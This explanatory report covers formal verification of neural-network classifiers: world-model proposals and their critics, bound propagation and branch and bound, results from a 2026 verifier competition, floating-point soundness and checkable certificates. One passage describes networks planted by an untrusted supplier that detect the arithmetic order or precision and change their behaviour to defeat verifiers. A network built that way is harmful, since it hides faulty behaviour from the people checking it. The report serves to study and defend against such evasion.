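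Their outline for such a car combines a set of driving rules with models of traffic, weather and human behaviour. Monitors check whether the car is still within its operational design domain. If it is not, a backup system takes over, which has to satisfy only a smaller set of core rules.

This approach lets engineers rely less on the classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two detectors fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates. A camera and a radar that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. This figure depends on the failures being independent, and heavy rain can impair both sensors at once.

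The world model still has to cover perception. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a property proved for the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 108,000 in an hour. For the guarantee to hold for that hour with 99% probability, ε can be at most about one in 11 million. Confirming such a low rate by testing would take more than 30 million independent samples without an error.

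Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs of this kind will not give strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the models that connect those symbols to the world are only approximations. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its software for bugs, but the tool could not prove that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and such a tool doesn't address the other 80%.

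Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the particular machine in front of them. For a camera system, the answer must cover more than software, because Vehicle's hash can detect a changed network file but not a scratched lens or a camera knocked out of position.

In a reply to Dickson's article, one reader objects that it attacks much more ambitious proposals than those of Dalrymple and colleagues. Predicting every effect of a DNA sequence on the human body may be impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest only a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, but it applies less to perception. A program can compare a DNA sequence with a list because the sequence is already a string of symbols, but nobody can list all the images that show a pedestrian.

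Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality closely enough. This is true of perception contracts, where engineers who have proved correctness must still measure conformance. But moving the problem can be useful, because engineers can measure an error in metres and know how large it may safely be, whereas they have no formula for "every obstacle gets the right label".

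### Extracting verified code from networks

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that developers use the most powerful networks to discover algorithms instead of deploying the networks themselves. AI systems would then turn those algorithms into ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. People would not have to read the proofs, because a checker of about 300 lines of Python could confirm them.

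Tegmark reports that when people wrote only the specification, AI systems produced a program proved to meet it in 27% of cases with the language Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny. On the easier task of proving code that people had already written, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark expected the first three figures to improve quickly too.

A second talk titled *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example of extraction. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract a Python program from it, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. This was possible because addition has a definition independent of the network, as the factorial did for Turing. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector would have no such definition to meet. Researchers could prove that it gives the same answers as the network, but then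 it would repeat the network's mistakes. A readable program might still help people find those mistakes.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and object recognition is one of the clearest examples. If that is right, extraction could cover a car's route planning and braking but leave its camera network in place. The boundary between the extracted programs and the network would still need something like a perception contract.

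Dickson and Dalrymple also disagree about how much advances in AI will help. Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but sees little evidence that it will solve the harder problems of modelling and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. For image labels, such a system could show people a picture of something that counts as a "pedestrian" under one proposed definition but not another, though people would still have to decide which definition is right.

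In November 2025, the funding agency ARIA, which runs Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain, announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools and would broaden the tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce formally verified products. One of its research questions is how to expand the types of systems that people can model formally and write safety specifications for. For a car, progress on that question could make proofs about braking and traffic much easier to produce, but the link from a real scene to the camera's pixels would still need measurements.

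## Why a proof depends on the network's architecture and arithmetic

A verifier has to prove that a particular network meets an exact specification. Two networks can give the same scores for every image and still differ in how hard they are to verify, because the verifier has to work through each network's layers and operations. A proof also depends on arithmetic, because most verifiers do their calculations with exact real numbers, while the computers that run the network round their results.

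### Bound propagation on a network with two pixels

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over a whole set of inputs. Take a network for pictures with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU units:

a = max(3x₁ − x₂, 0) and b = max(3x₁, 0).

The correct label's score is b + 0.5, and the only other label's score is a. The property to prove is that the margin m = b + 0.5 − a is positive for every picture.

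The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest values of each term. Since 3x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, a lies between 0 and 3, and so does b. These ranges allow a margin as low as 0 + 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the proof fails. But no picture has this margin, because b is 0 only when x₁ is 0, and a is 3 only when x₁ is 1.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Let z = 3x₁ − x₂ be the input to the first ReLU, with lowest value l = −1 and highest value u = 3. The tightest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this range is

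max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = 0.75(z + 1).

The line is exact at both ends of the range. At z = 0, it gives 0.75, while the true value is 0. Substituting 3x₁ − x₂ for z gives a ≤ 2.25x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 0.75. The other unit always equals 3x₁, because 3x₁ is never negative. The margin is therefore at least

3x₁ + 0.5 − (2.25x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 0.75) = 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.25.

This has a minimum of −0.25, reached when both pixels are black, so the proof narrowly fails again. For that picture, z is 0 and the true margin is 0.5. The whole difference comes from the gap of 0.75 at z = 0.

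A unit is called stable if its input never changes sign over the set, as with b, and unstable if it does, as with a. Stable units add no error. In a deep network the errors build up, because each layer's l and u are computed from the limits on earlier layers, and a wider range between l and u leaves a larger gap under the line.

Deeper networks also need lower bounds on the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds it, so a verifier can choose α separately for each unit. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the final bound.

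### Branch and bound

A verifier that fails to prove a property directly can split the problem into cases. If z ≥ 0, then a is exactly 3x₁ − x₂, and the margin is x₂ + 0.5. If z ≤ 0, then a is 0, and the margin is 3x₁ + 0.5. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the property holds.

| Method | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.25 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.5 |
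| True minimum | 0.5 |

This procedure is called branch and bound. The α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify* describes it as a loop that splits the hard regions and bounds each part. The loop ends when the verifier has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. A split can also shrink the region to search. In the case z ≤ 0, for example, 3x₁ is at most x₂, so x₁ cannot exceed 1/3.

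The verifier can also split the inputs. In the two-pixel example, repeatedly halving the range of x₁ gives a proof with three parts: 0 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2, and 1/2 to 1. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can split the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones.

A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Good verifiers avoid most of them by splitting the most important units first and stopping as soon as a bound is tight enough.

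### The same function in a form that is harder to verify

The number of unstable units depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. In the two-pixel network, replace the stable unit b with two units:

max(3x₁ − 1, 0) − max(1 − 3x₁, 0) + 1.

This still equals 3x₁, because max(w, 0) − max(−w, 0) = w for every number w. So the new network gives every picture the same scores as before. But both new units are unstable, and the best lower bound that straight lines can give for the margin drops from −0.25 to −0.67.

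Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes this kind of change automatically to produce harder tests for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided all 120 queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, which includes both original and altered networks, proving 96 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 24. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never splits a problem into cases, also found 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 properties.

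### Operations that need their own bounds

The line u(z − l)/(u − l) is valid only for ReLU. Every other non-linear operation needs its own bound and a proof that the bound is sound.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, is the easiest to adapt. Since max(p, q) = q + max(p − q, 0), the line that bounds ReLU also works here. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, it gives max(p, q) ≤ (p + q + 1)/2. When both values are 0, this bound is 0.5, although the true maximum is 0. A pooling unit with four inputs needs three of these pairwise steps, each of which can add error.

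Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With three scores between 0 and 1, the first output is lowest when its own score is 0 and the others are 1, which gives 1/(1 + 2e), or about 0.16. It is highest when its own score is 1 and the others are 0, which gives e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. The other two outputs have the same range, so a box formed from these ranges includes a point where all three outputs are about 0.58 and add up to about 1.73. A tighter bound has to preserve some of the relationship between the outputs, which involves exponentials and a division.

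A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and combines information from different patches through attention, its main operation. Attention multiplies numbers computed from one patch by numbers computed from another, applies softmax to the results, and uses the outputs to weight a further set of numbers. Both factors in these multiplications change with the image, whereas every multiplication in a ReLU network has a fixed weight as one factor.

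A bound on such a product follows from the fact that (p − l_p)(q − l_q) is never negative when l_p and l_q are the lowest values of p and q. Multiplying this out gives

pq ≥ l_q p + l_p q − l_p l_q.

If p and q both range from −1 to 1, the lower bound on their product at p = q = 0 is −1, while the true product is 0. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the bounds exact on both halves, but no split point does this for a product. Halving both ranges cuts the largest gap between the bound and the product to a quarter, and further splits shrink the gap but never close it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* extends branch and bound to these multiplications and to smooth functions such as the sigmoid and sine. The method is part of α,β-CROWN.

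Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer has only two values, 0.01 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Swapping the values changes each of them by 0.01 but changes each output by 2. In practice, developers add a small constant before dividing, which makes the jump less abrupt, but the verifier still has to bound a division by a quantity that depends on the image.

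Batch normalisation avoids this problem. After training, it uses a fixed mean and a fixed standard deviation, so it only multiplies each value by a constant and adds another. Linear bounds pass through it without loss.

A tool can verify only networks whose operations it supports. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, and it took part in 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Some operations are hard to bound even for tools that support them. The traffic-sign networks, for example, use the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, so an input known only to lie between −0.001 and 0.001 can produce either output.

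### Vision transformers and VGG-16 in the competition

The developers of α,β-CROWN designed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark and simplified the networks to make verification feasible:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

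The networks use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation and have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The number of patches also matters. A CIFAR-10 image has only four patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each attention head compares 16 pairs. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 such patches and 38,416 pairs.

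The benchmark has 200 queries with a pixel budget of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the properties, and PyRAT proved 70. Both tools would probably have proved a larger share on randomly chosen images, because the designers removed the images that a basic version of bound propagation could already verify.

One tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200, and it got the full score because no other tool produced a valid counterexample. ACT's claim may be right, but the competition offers little evidence either way. The designers had removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

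VGG-16, a network for ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as these transformers, but it contains only convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLU units and max pooling. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, and three other tools proved at least 15. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, included properties that let anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values change.

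Changing one pixel does not affect most units in the network's early layers. The first layer has about 3.2 million units, but each takes input from only a 3 × 3 square of pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of them. The verifier can compute all the others exactly.

When every pixel can change, memory becomes a problem. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 units. Expressing each as a linear function of all 150,528 input values takes about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. The GPU that most teams used in the competition has 24 gigabytes, so a verifier has to work in batches or use coarser bounds.

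*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) treats GPU memory as the practical limit on verification. Standard programs keep the weights and coefficients on a single GPU. The paper adapts two techniques for training large models on several GPUs, so that no single GPU has to hold them all.

### Training for verification

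One kind of certified training uses interval bounds. It computes the range of each score over the box around each training image, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst scores in those ranges give the right label. This favours networks for which simple bounds are tight.

All six networks in the certified-accuracy table came from a method that combines this approach with training on attacked images. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen chose 60 of the queries used for that table, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had left undecided, and set an average limit of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, and NeuralSAT, which ranked fourth overall, decided 20.

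A verifier can prove a property only if the network satisfies it, which also depends on how the network was trained. A benchmark from the developers of the verifier CORA uses networks with the same architecture trained in three ways. The best tools found counterexamples to 127 of its 180 properties and proved 25.

### Proofs based on how a network works

Bound propagation does not require understanding how a network solves its task. A proof about an ordinary program usually relies on knowing what each part does. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2025), Matthew Daggitt considers such a proof infeasible for neural networks in an interactive theorem prover, because the networks are massive and have no parts with a clear meaning.

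In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found such parts in very small transformers that have to return the largest of a few whole numbers. By examining the networks' weights, they worked out that attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the most heavily weighted number to the output.

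The longest proof of a lower limit on each network's accuracy runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. A proof that uses the network's mechanism can be much shorter. For instance, it can show that a larger number always receives more attention than a smaller one by a certain amount, without listing the sequences in which they appear.

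Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter limits on accuracy. The main obstacle was noise in the weights, because a proof must allow for the worst case at each small deviation from the ideal mechanism. These allowances add up until the proved accuracy is far below the real one.

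These networks are much simpler than an image classifier, and their task, like addition, has an exact definition.

### How much expertise a proof requires

Someone who wants to verify a standard ReLU network no longer has to understand its mechanism or write a verifier. Kaulen built SuperSimple to show how far a non-expert could get with well-known methods. It first runs an attack to look for a counterexample and then applies linear bounds once with default slopes and once with optimised ones. If neither succeeds, it returns "unknown". The table shows results for the 3,373 queries in the regular track of the 2026 competition:

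| | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,161 | 1,007 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 1,947 | 544 |
| All decided queries | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,551 |
| Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | 1 | 0 | 14 |

SuperSimple decided about half as many queries as the winner, but most of its results were counterexamples, which a standard attack can find. It produced only 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. It proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. This understates its ability, because the benchmarks' designers had removed the images that basic linear bounds could verify. On a benchmark for classifying malware, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner.

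Vibecheck is better evidence about whether experts still have to write the software. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second with 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on research papers going back to 2018. Wehbe and Bak also worked on an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh. It ran without a GPU and entered only about half the benchmarks.

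Vibecheck's developers, who include Stanley Bak, already had experience in the field, however. Stony Brook University's page *Stanley Bak* lists neural-network verification first among Bak's research interests. Bak also helps organise the competition, wrote the first version of nnenum, and proposed or co-proposed three of the benchmarks. Vibecheck combines published methods, including bound propagation and the star sets that nnenum uses, with a way of running branch and bound on a GPU that its developers call "maybe new".

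The competition report does not separate Claude's contribution from the experts'. The experts would have known which methods to combine and how to recognise a suspicious proof. They could also test each version on public benchmarks. Vibecheck therefore shows that experts can leave much of the programming to AI, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people who know nothing about verification.

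Using an existing tool can also take skill, because the best settings differ between networks. NeuralSAT's developers report that it needs no such tuning.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Computers usually run neural networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, this format cannot represent every whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴.

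Rounding can remove a property that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|). With real numbers, its value never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it can. At x = 16,777,216, the denominator rounds down to x, and the result is 1. At the next available number, 16,777,218, the denominator rounds up to 16,777,220, and the result is about 0.9999999. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss this decrease.

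The order of additions also matters. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones together first gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. The car-parts maker Continental (2026) uses this example in slides about verification. A verifier that adds the ones first calculates that the sum can only be 2⁵³ + 2, which is correct for real numbers. But a computer that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time gets 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's limits.

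Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, attacked verifiers with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed program computes.

Such an attack requires someone to plant the detector in the network, which is a realistic concern when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are nearly equal.

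An ONNX file lists a network's operations, such as matrix multiplication, but does not fix the order in which a computer adds the products. One layer of VGG-16 adds 25,088 products for each unit, and a GPU may group them differently from an ordinary processor, which can slightly change the result. ONNX has no formal semantics, so no official mathematical definition determines which result is right. The meaning of an operation can also change between versions of ONNX. Roy and colleagues stress that anyone reporting a verification result should record the version, which people sometimes omit.

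A verifier could cover every order of addition by widening its bounds to allow for rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of a sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 25,088 products, that is 0.15% of the sum of absolute values. Adding this allowance at every unit would loosen the bounds in later layers. Continental reports two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders of addition.

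*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results. It proposes JET, a GPU-based solver that accounts for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on a CPU.

The competition's 2026 rules deal with part of this problem. The organisers now run every reported counterexample in the same version of ONNX Runtime. The input gets no tolerance, but the output can miss the required condition by up to 0.0001 and the tool still gets full points. If a counterexample relies on this tolerance, the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both receive points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using one software version makes such borderline cases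 reproducible but doesn't settle in general which answer is right.

### Tests with known answers

If a tool reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or there may be a counterexample that the attacks missed.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to avoid this problem by hiding counterexamples in some of its queries where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The 2026 version has 60 queries. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and left the other seven unresolved. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly but got one wrong, its only mistake in the competition. NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and received eight penalties.

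Another benchmark uses logical formulas with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 100 formulas of true-or-false variables, half of which have a solution, and encoded each one as a ReLU network. The network's property has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed queries whose answers they could work out mathematically in advance. They found a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers. They also measured what makes a query difficult and found that the features responsible differ between verifiers, so one tool may be able to handle a network that another cannot.

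### Proofs that another program can check

Testing a verifier can reveal mistakes but can't show that it has none. Proving that a mature verifier is free of errors is close to infeasible because the program is too complex, according to Desmartin, Isac and colleagues in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program can check.

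The two-pixel network shows what a certificate contains. The verifier has to show that no picture has a margin of 0 or less. Its certificate records the split at z = 0 and, for each case, a list of multipliers for the known inequalities:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |
| z ≤ 0 | 3x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 0 and −x₁ ≤ 0 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |

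Both sums are false, so neither case contains a counterexample. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover all possibilities and that the sums are right. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding these multipliers can take a long search, but the checker needs only multiplication and addition to verify them.

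Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove the checker sound. An error in Marabou can still prevent a proof, but it can't make the checker accept a false one.

Certificates take extra work to produce, and a proof with millions of cases needs a very long one. alabsystems' verifier *ny* produces certificates with exact fractions for some of its proofs but turns them off in competition mode. Such a certificate can describe the network's weights without rounding, since a floating-point weight is an exact fraction.

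The proof describes exact arithmetic on the network's weights. To cover the deployed program, it also has to show that the margin between the top two scores is larger than any rounding error. In the two-pixel network, the margin is at least 0.5 and the rounding errors are below one millionth, so rounding cannot change the label on any computer that uses 32-bit arithmetic. If an image's top two scores are almost equal, the proof could be correct and the deployed network could still return the wrong label.
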